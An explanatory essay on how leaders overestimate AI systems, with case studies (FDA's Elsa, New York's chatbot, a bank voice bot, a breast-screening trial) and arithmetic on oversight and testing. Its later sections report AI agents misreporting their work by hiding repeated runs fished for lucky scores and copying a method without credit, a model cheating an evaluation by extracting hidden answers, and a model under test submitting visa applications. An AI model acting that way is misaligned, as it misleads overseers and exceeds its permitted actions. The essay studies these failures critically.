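Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) read long technical documents to help decide which medicines companies may sell to Americans. In spring 2025, the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, told all of its centers to start deploying generative AI immediately and to finish by 30 June. He said he was "blown away" by a pilot with scientific reviewers. The press release (FDA, 2025) quoted a deputy office director who said that work that used to take three days now took minutes. Makary did not announce how many reviewers had taken part in the pilot or how often the AI had been wrong.

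The tool, called Elsa, launched on 2 June, almost a month early. *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) quotes Makary's story of a reviewer who cut a job of two to three days to six minutes. At eight hours a day, that is at least 160 times faster. Makary did not say whether the six minutes included checking the result. If checking took four hours, a two-day job would go only about four times faster.

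Staff who spoke to Al-Faruque anonymously disagreed about Elsa. One reviewer uploaded test reports, asked questions about them, checked the answers and found only two minor mistakes. Two senior officials found that Elsa gave outdated answers about who ran the agency. One of them explained that the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, had no data from after April 2024.

Later in June, the FDA's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate" because it has to cite sources when staff work on documents. According to Regulatory Focus' *FDA* (2025), he then clarified that this applied only when staff used it with document libraries, and that otherwise it could hallucinate like any other language model. Even the narrower claim was too strong, because an answer can cite a real document and still misstate it. In BioSpace's *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around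 Readiness, Legality*, the Stanford data scientist James Zou says models can hallucinate even when they summarize documents. Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School adds that giving a model documents to draw on may make the remaining errors harder to spot.

Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* recounts CNN's July interviews with six current and former FDA employees. Three had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes, and three said it made up studies. In NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, a reviewer describes giving up on Elsa for letters to drug companies because it invented FDA guidance. One invented document was believable enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for it.

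Makary told CNN that he had "not heard those specific concerns", according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. If that was true, the commissioner had heard about the six minutes but not about a fault that some reviewers were already working around. He and Walsh had reason to know that errors were possible. Elsa carried a notice that staff should verify its answers, and one of them told CNN that it could "potentially hallucinate". (Gizmodo attributes the remark to Makary and Futurism to Walsh.) However, Bahner and colleagues' experiment suggests that a general warning may not replace seeing a system fail.

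The FDA replied that CNN had mischaracterized its information and relied on "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version. Gizmodo asked what was inaccurate and got no answer. The health department, which oversees the FDA, told NOTUS that all language models hallucinate and that the agency had added guardrails, disclaimers and training.

The agency kept expanding Elsa. In December 2025, the FDA announced that more than 70% of staff used it voluntarily, and gave all employees optional agents for multi-step work. Version 4.0, released in May 2026, lets staff build their own agents. The FDA says that human experts verify all inputs, analysis and use of the output. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Makary and Walsh had both left by July, but that the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, still called AI a top priority.

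Such wide voluntary use suggests that many staff find Elsa worthwhile, though they may use it mainly for low-risk tasks. It is weak evidence of accuracy, and the FDA's leaders gave no error rate in any of these announcements. Outsiders can tell that Walsh's first statement was wrong, but without an error rate they cannot tell how much he and Makary overestimated Elsa in general.

### New York City's business chatbot

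In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) describes a recording of a March 2024 panel at which Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, said the chatbot had "garnered trust". Kim also mentioned an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds had led to a lawsuit, and said, "That can't happen to government."

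The city's chatbot was already making errors of this kind. On 29 March, The Markup and another newsroom, THE CITY, reported that the chatbot had told them employers could take workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. City rules forbid all three, with rare exceptions for vouchers.

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online. He conceded that it was "wrong in some areas" and promised to fix the problems (Fortune, *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*, 2024). The city's technology office told Engadget (2024) that the site had given thousands of people accurate answers and advised users to double-check them. The city also added a more prominent warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. The chatbot answered yes when The Markup asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice.

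Better evidence of its reliability came in December 2025, in the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The auditors and the technology office disagreed about how well the chatbot worked:

| Measure | Technology office | Auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Over 95% | 84.8% to 92.7% in August 2025 |
| Negative feedback | About 2.25% of all responses | 71% of people who rated an answer |
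| Inconsistent answers | None in the August report | Found in their own tests |

Much of the disagreement was about the denominator. To calculate accuracy, the office divided by the number of "recorded" prompts, while the auditors divided by the number of questions people had asked. If the auditors used the office's count of accurate answers, they treated every unrecorded question as a failure, which may be too harsh. But the office had also left out answers it had itself marked as having "room for improvement".

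The two feedback figures could come from the same complaints. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions and 70 people rated an answer, 50 of them negatively. Those 50 negative ratings are 71% of all ratings and about 2.3% of all questions. Neither figure is an error rate. The office assumed that everyone who didn't rate an answer was satisfied, while the auditors counted only the people who rated one, and the people who rated may have been unhappier than the rest.

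In simple tests of their own, the auditors asked the chatbot about business trash disposal. It replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. It also answered a question about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old". An official who read only the office's August report would not have learned of any inconsistency. The staff who compiled that report worked much closer to the chatbot than the mayor did, yet their figures were more favorable than the auditors'.

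Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said it cost about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). A member of Mamdani's transition team had seen the press coverage and suggested cutting the chatbot as a possible saving. If Mamdani relied on that coverage, he was also judging from selected output, in this case failures. "Functionally unusable" is a harsher judgment than even the auditors' lowest accuracy figure supports. Closing the chatbot may still have been right, because a business owner who follows a wrong answer can break the law.

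### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" for telephone calls. The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. Staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were rising. The union's *WIN* describes the bank offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones.

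The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank reversed the cuts in August and confirmed to Information Age that its decision had been incorrect. In a statement to HRD, reported in *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank apologized and said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", but did not list them. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports that the bank let the 45 employees keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave.

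The bank and its staff could both have been right about the calls. If weekly calls had risen by 5,000 and the bot had handled 2,000 of them, staff would still have had 3,000 more to answer each week.

Even the bank's own figure does not obviously justify the cuts. Two thousand calls a week shared among 45 people is about 44 each, and those calls would have to average about 51 minutes to fill a 38-hour week. The bank may have had other reasons to think it needed fewer people, but a manager who knew how long calls usually took could have questioned this one with simple arithmetic.

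The bot may have handled its calls well. The bank mainly misjudged how much labor the bot saved, not how reliably it worked, unless some of the extra calls came from customers the bot had failed to help.

### Breast screening in a randomized trial

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely take over part of this work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or reading with AI. In the AI group, the system assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them find cancers.

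| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed later, between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis. Sánchez also describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found that reading work was 44% lower with AI and false alarms did not increase.

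The detection rates depend on cancers that nobody could see on the day of the screening, so the researchers had to wait up to two years for them to appear. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates imply that screening with AI found about 339 of 421 cancers (80.5%) and missed about 82. A vendor's demonstration could have included all of the detected cancers and none of the missed ones.

The trial also had a comparison group, which a demonstration usually lacks. Screening with AI missed one cancer in five, compared with about one in four for standard reading. A hospital manager who heard only the first figure might reject AI screening.

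The researchers also decided in advance that they would count the AI as no worse than standard reading only if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in later cancers. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI narrowly met that criterion. Summaries of the trial can omit this uncertainty. ecancer reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in later years, although the data are also consistent with no reduction or a small increase. An official who reads only that sentence will be more confident of the benefit than the researchers are.

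In one large trial, screening with AI found about 75 more cancers than standard reading, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the other cancers AI found may have been slow-growing ones that would have surfaced after the trial ended or never caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

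Gommers and colleagues conclude that health services may consider adopting the system. Results from routine screening elsewhere are also encouraging. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in Denmark's program rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, and the reading workload fell by about a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither program assigned women at random, so other differences may explain some of the gains.

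MASAI tested radiologists and AI working together, which can give very different results from testing the AI alone. Sánchez describes another trial, in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic problems with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A hospital that bought the model because of the 92% would have overestimated how much it would help the doctors. Trials can also miss slow changes. In a before-and-after study of colonoscopy, the share of examinations in which unaided doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely.

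### How the decision-makers were distant

Leaders can be distant from the work because they see selected output, see few runs, leave checking and repair to others, or do not know the field. The table compares the cases using public statements, so leaders may have seen more than it shows.

| Decision-makers | Output they cited | Number of runs | Who did the checking and repair | Could they spot errors? |
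|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA leaders | Reviewers' success stories | A pilot of unstated size | Reviewers | Some could, since Makary is a doctor |
| New York officials | Praise in 2024, weekly totals by 2025 | Thousands, as totals | The technology office and users | Probably, if they read the answers |
| Commonwealth Bank managers | Call numbers | Thousands, as totals | Call-center staff | Not from call numbers alone |
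| MASAI researchers | Results from randomly assigned women | About 53,000 women with AI | Radiologists | Not all at once, but more after two years |

Ignorance of the field does not explain the New York case well. Kim ran the department that helps small businesses, and probably knew that an employer can't take workers' tips. He or his staff could have found the problem in an afternoon by typing in basic questions, as the reporters did.

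The bank's managers had a figure based on thousands of calls, but it did not measure how much work remained for staff. More data of the same kind would not have helped, but overtime records or a conversation with a team leader might have. The FDA's leaders listened to people close to the work, but they publicly quoted only those with impressive results.

### Cost, publicity and knowing gambles

Distance is only one possible explanation for these decisions. Leaders under pressure to save money may deploy a system they know is worse than the people it replaces. The FDA launched Elsa after the government fired thousands of its employees, and BioSpace reports that the administration had also proposed cutting the health department's budget by 25%. The Finance Sector Union accused Commonwealth Bank of using AI as a cover for cutting costs.

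An AI assistant at the Swedish payments company Klarna handled 2.3 million customer-service chats in its first month in 2024, about two-thirds of the total, according to CX Dive. In February 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that AI could already do all the jobs that humans do. By May, he was investing in human support again. He said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality (Fortune, 2025).

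Evidence of how Klarna's customers fared is limited. Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* mentions frustrated customers but gives no figures, and Klarna reported a 25% drop in repeat issues, which suggests that many answers solved the problem. Klarna also kept using AI. It told Fortune that it was "very much still AI-first", and CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* argues that it adjusted its approach without retreating. According to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, Klarna said by early 2026 that the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, up from 700 in 2024.

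Siemiatkowski's explanation of cost pressure does not rule out distance, because cost pressure can affect what a leader looks at. A chief executive who judges a chatbot by the number of chats it handles and the salaries it saves will learn little about the quality of its answers. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know what quality Siemiatkowski expected at the time. If he expected quality to fall and accepted this, he did not misjudge the AI. But his remark that AI could do every job suggests that he misjudged it.

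Leaders may also exaggerate to compete or attract attention. Siemiatkowski wanted Klarna to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", and Adams promised "the best chatbot system on the globe". Their public praise is therefore weak evidence of what they believed. Kim's comment about Air Canada is somewhat stronger evidence, because anyone could test the chatbot online. If he had known about its answers on tips and cash, he would have had little reason to invite the comparison.

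The New York case has the most evidence that decision-makers knowingly took a risk. Before the reporters' investigation, the chatbot's page warned of "incorrect, harmful or biased content". At the March panel, a co-founder of the firm that helped build the chatbot told people to expect "some bumps". Adams's chief adviser later compared it to MapQuest, an early online map service that had improved after a bad start.

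But people who expect errors can still underestimate their number or seriousness, and Kim's remarks suggest that he did. The hoped-for improvement was also slow. Almost two years after the launch, the chatbot still gave different answers to the same question, and the technology office had no plans to end its test phase. The FDA may have had better reason to expect Elsa to improve. Elsa's usefulness was limited in 2025 because it had no access to agency files, and the agency began connecting it to them in 2026. There is no public information on whether Elsa now invents fewer studies.

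A gamble can also look better to the person who makes it than to the people who bear the risk. If the New York chatbot improved, Adams would get the credit, but a café owner who followed its advice about tips could face a penalty in the meantime.

### What case reports leave out

Failures make better news than routine successes. Suppose organizations launch 1,000 AI systems and 100 fail. If reporters cover half of the failures and 1% of the successes, they will write about 50 failures and 9 successes. Failures would make up about 85% of the stories but only 10% of the launches. Companies' announcements have the opposite bias, and some failures never become public, such as when a reviewer does not notice that a study is invented.

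Excessive caution is even harder to find in the news. When an executive turns down an agent that would have worked well, no customer receives a wrong answer and no union goes to a tribunal. So a long list of embarrassing launches cannot show that leaders overestimate AI more often than they underestimate it.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. An FDA insider who was not involved in developing Elsa told BioSpace they had heard it was "nowhere near ready to launch". Knowing about the reports of invented studies makes this sound like a warning that leaders should have heeded. If Makary had asked around in June 2025, he might just as easily have spoken to the reviewer who found two minor mistakes. To find out whether such warnings predict failure, researchers would have to collect them before many launches, including launches that went well.

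They would also need to record what people expected. In the FDA, New York and Commonwealth Bank cases, nobody published estimates of the system's success rate from both leaders and staff before the launch. The Swedish researchers measured the success rate carefully but did not report what hospital managers or radiologists had expected.

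## Oversight by people who see reports and summaries

After an organization launches an AI system, someone has to decide how closely people should watch it. In a law firm that uses an AI agent, for example, someone decides how many of the agent's contracts a lawyer reads before they go out. That person often works from reports that depend on these checks, so a leader who overestimates the agent may cut the checks that would have revealed that misjudgment.

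### From misjudgment to weaker checks

Suppose the firm pays a lawyer $200 to read each contract, 5% of the agent's contracts contain a serious fault, and the lawyer catches 80% of the faults. Reading prevents 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 faults per contract, so it is worth the money if a fault costs more than $200 / 0.04, or $5,000. A managing partner who thinks that only 1% of contracts are faulty will put this threshold at $25,000. If a fault costs $10,000, the partner will cancel a check that prevents $400 of losses for every $200 spent. If a fault costs $1,000 or $50,000, the partner's mistake makes no difference, because the right decision is the same at either fault rate.

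Checking fewer contracts also reduces the number of faults reported to the partner. Suppose the agent drafts 1,000 contracts a month, 50 of them faulty. Lawyers who read them all will catch about 40 faults, but if they read a random 200, they will catch about 8. The number of reported faults falls by 80% even though the agent has not improved. If the partner mistakes this for an improvement and cuts the sample to 20 contracts, there is a 44% chance that the next month's report will contain no faults at all.

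The partner could avoid this mistake by asking for the number of faults per contract read, which averages about 4% however many contracts are read. This works only if the lawyers choose the contracts at random.

The evidence for each step varies in strength:

| Step | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A leader overestimates the system | Executives gave more positive answers than staff in most surveys | Leaders' estimates compared with a measured success rate |
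| The leader cuts the checks | NASA managers suggested cutting software tests that had gone well | Studies of managers deciding how much checking to pay for |
| Reviewers find fewer errors | Simple arithmetic, unless the remaining checks are better targeted | Little |
| Fewer errors reach the leader | The FDA's commissioner said he had not heard about Elsa's invented studies | How often this happens |
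| The leader takes silence for success | New York's technology office assumed that users who gave no rating were satisfied | Studies that follow the same leaders over time |

The experiments on simulated spacecraft partly support the second step, since students who had never seen the aid fail checked it less. But those students were operators deciding how to spend their own time. Nobody has followed the whole sequence in one organization. The sequence may also stop without a reviewer catching the fault, because a customer can reveal it by complaining or suing.

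### When the agent writes the report

AI laboratories give research tasks to agents, and the agents often write the reports on what they did. A research director who reads only these reports is relying on the agents to describe their own performance.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a better technique for the later stages of training an AI model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with one from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. In that method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

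On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding improvements outside the task. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The agents' write-ups made their work look better than it was. When the methods failed to help, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs of a useless method will typically beat the method's average by about 1.5 standard deviations. Fable 5 wrote in its record of its work that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them in its own.

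Owen and Bye are unsure whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. They also point out that the write-ups were not directly untrue. Each method was described in detail, but the write-ups left out that it hardly worked, already existed, or both, so a director could check every sentence and still be misled. Epoch's staff found the problems by examining the results and the agents' records, which takes much longer than reading a summary.

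The problem persisted in newer models. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the human paper, scored highest with a method based on a partial copy of the human one. Its write-up did not acknowledge the source. This was one research task, so it cannot show how often agents' reports mislead.

In another study, the agents were more candid but their work was still poor. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing time for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

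The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. Their scientific judgment was much weaker. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often after small tests, and left more than half of their model budget unspent. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap".

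Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents disclosed that their own review tool had rated their drafts "Weak Reject". But the agents gave too much weight to good news. Three outside AI tools also reviewed the drafts, and the most lenient one recommended accepting early versions. Both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports, although the other two had been far more critical.

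The AI reviews included many of the objections that the human authors later made, but mixed them with a lot of minor complaints. Someone far from the research could read the full list and still not know which faults ruined the paper.

The study also recorded what twelve of its collaborators, all of whom worked on AI research, evaluation or policy, expected before they saw any results. Ten correctly predicted that the agents would take shortcuts. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. Even people who know the field can therefore underestimate agents at one part of a job while anticipating their failures at another.

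The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Repeating one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. Stronger models have since come out.

A director short of time might ask a second AI to review the first one's work. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports that AI reviewers gave an agent's papers favorable or borderline ratings for a workshop, but it does not compare these ratings with human decisions. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers usually rejected the two poor papers. Because the study included no good agent-written papers, the reviewers may have recognized poor work or may simply reject most papers.

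Summaries of outside measurements can also omit important information. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. An executive who receives only one of these numbers cannot tell how much it depends on how METR counted cheating.

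### Rules for people who approve AI systems

Most rules on human oversight address the people who watch a system in use. For example, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to supply high-risk systems in a way that helps overseers understand the systems' limits and "remain aware" of automation bias. High-risk systems include some that employers use to screen job applicants.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable. According to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, the rules for high-risk systems listed in the act's Annex III, including hiring systems, will apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for other high-risk systems will follow in 2028.

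This provision protects overseers from automation bias, but the executive who buys a hiring system and decides how many people will oversee it is usually not one of them. That decision determines the overseers' workload, and people are more likely to become complacent when several tasks compete for their attention. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on the companies that supply AI neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether a manual contains a warning but not whether overseers remember it while they work.

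The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a nonbinding agreement the United States launched in 2023, covers people in more senior roles. It calls on states to train personnel who "use or approve the use" of military AI, a group that includes commanders who authorize a targeting system but never operate it. The training should help them understand what a system can and cannot do and reduce the risk of automation bias. But the evidence that such training works is weak. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the public did, but their knowledge of AI did not explain the difference.

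Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI's owner SpaceX have agreed to give their boards more information about safety under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates in December that the companies agreed on.

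| Layer | Its job | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
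| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three and make sure the company fixes problems | Aims to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The committee members will be far from the work, but they will at least hear from people who do not report to the chief executive. The accord is voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline, so a committee could hold its first meeting before it has any audit results. The auditors will examine the laboratories' safety controls, so a law firm could not learn from a clean report how often an agent writes a faulty contract.

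Outside evaluators may also need a company's permission to publish. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation because the company had shared sensitive information. The summary still reported that the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, but readers cannot tell whether the review removed other unfavorable results. A board committee would be better off receiving the evaluator's report directly, before management edits it.

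### Which remedies have support

Statistics and small experiments support some ways of correcting leaders' judgments, but none of the experiments tested executives deciding how closely to supervise agents.

The best-supported remedy is to have experts review a random sample of ordinary output. Random selection removes the bias of a demonstration, and experts can spot errors that a leader would miss. To estimate a fault rate of around 10% to within 5 percentage points, a firm would need to review about 140 contracts, which would take about 93 hours at 40 minutes each.

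The lawyers who review the sample will miss some faults, so the firm could estimate how many by secretly adding contracts with known faults. If the lawyers catch 80% of the planted faults and find real ones in 8% of the agent's contracts, the true fault rate is probably about 10%. This assumes the planted faults are as hard to spot as the real ones. A sample of 140 would still probably miss a disaster that happens once in a thousand contracts.

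Epoch AI has tried a similar approach on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes giving models tasks that the organization does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and grading the results by the standards it expects of its staff. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, meaning that they met about two-thirds of the grading criteria, not that they finished two-thirds of the tasks acceptably.

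A later test of six models included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch's employee standard. An executive who relied on the index could pick the strongest model and still overestimate how ready it was for this work. Another organization would need to test models on its own tasks, since its work and standards will differ.

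Decision-makers can also use statistics to set a threshold for repeated runs before a pilot goes live. Suppose a firm wants to let an agent work unchecked only if it succeeds more than 95% of the time. It can choose a test that an agent with a success rate of exactly 95% would have at most a 5% chance of passing. The table shows three such tests, assuming independent runs on randomly chosen tasks.

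| Runs | Failures allowed | Chance that a 95% agent passes | Chance that a 98% agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% | 44% |
| 181 | 4 | 5% | 70% |

All three tests are equally good at rejecting the 95% agent, but the shortest also rejects the 98% agent most of the time. A firm that wants to be strict without rejecting good agents therefore needs more runs. Choosing the test in advance also makes it harder for a leader already committed to the project to excuse a poor result. The firm would need to test again when the model changes. Rabanser and colleagues' measurements suggest that it should also vary the wording of the instructions.

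Experiments directly support exposing people to real failures, but they tested only small groups of operators. In the Berlin experiments, seeing an aid miss faults changed students' behavior more than a warning did, but only for the kind of failure they had seen. A leader might therefore learn more from several different kinds of failure than from one memorable failure. Seeing only failures would lead them to underestimate the system's reliability, so they also need to know how often each kind occurs.

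Incident reports are most useful for rare failures, which a single practitioner may never see. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force told laboratories in October to report incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the task force's first action to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. A table of average success rates could easily omit a failure like this.

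A company that checks less will find fewer incidents to report. If leaders reward teams for reporting few incidents, they give those teams a reason to stop looking. Each report should therefore include how much output the team checked and how it chose what to check. There is little evidence on whether incident reports make leaders' estimates of reliability more accurate.

Hands-on use by leaders, which Levie recommends, has the weakest support as a way to improve judgment. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial used AI on their own projects for many hours and still believed it had made them faster when it had slowed them down. A chief executive who uses an agent to summarize email will also learn little about how it drafts contracts. Still, trying a system takes little effort and can reveal obvious faults, such as those in New York's chatbot. Leaders would learn more by checking a random batch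 of the agent's work alongside a practitioner who can point out what they missed.

### The cost of too much caution

Any of these remedies could make a leader reject a system that is better than the alternative. Suppose 12% of the contracts that a firm's lawyers write by hand contain a serious fault, compared with 8% of those that an agent drafts and a lawyer checks. A managing partner who refuses the agent because 8% sounds dangerous will end up with 40 more contracts with serious faults in every 1,000. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, screening with AI still missed some cancers, but a smaller share than standard reading did.

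Excessive checking also wastes money. With the figures from the earlier example, reading a contract to prevent a $2,000 fault costs $200 and saves $80 on average. A partner who believes the fault rate is 20%, when it is actually 5%, will think the check saves $320 and keep paying for it.

A leader who underestimates an agent but uses it with full checks can discover the mistake, because the lawyers will find fewer faults than expected. Refusing to use the agent provides no such evidence, but the firm could get some by having it draft contracts alongside the lawyers for a few months, without sending its drafts to clients. This costs extra, and the firm would need experts to grade both sets of contracts without knowing who wrote them. If they graded only the agent's, the partner would learn its fault rate but would still have to guess the lawyers'.
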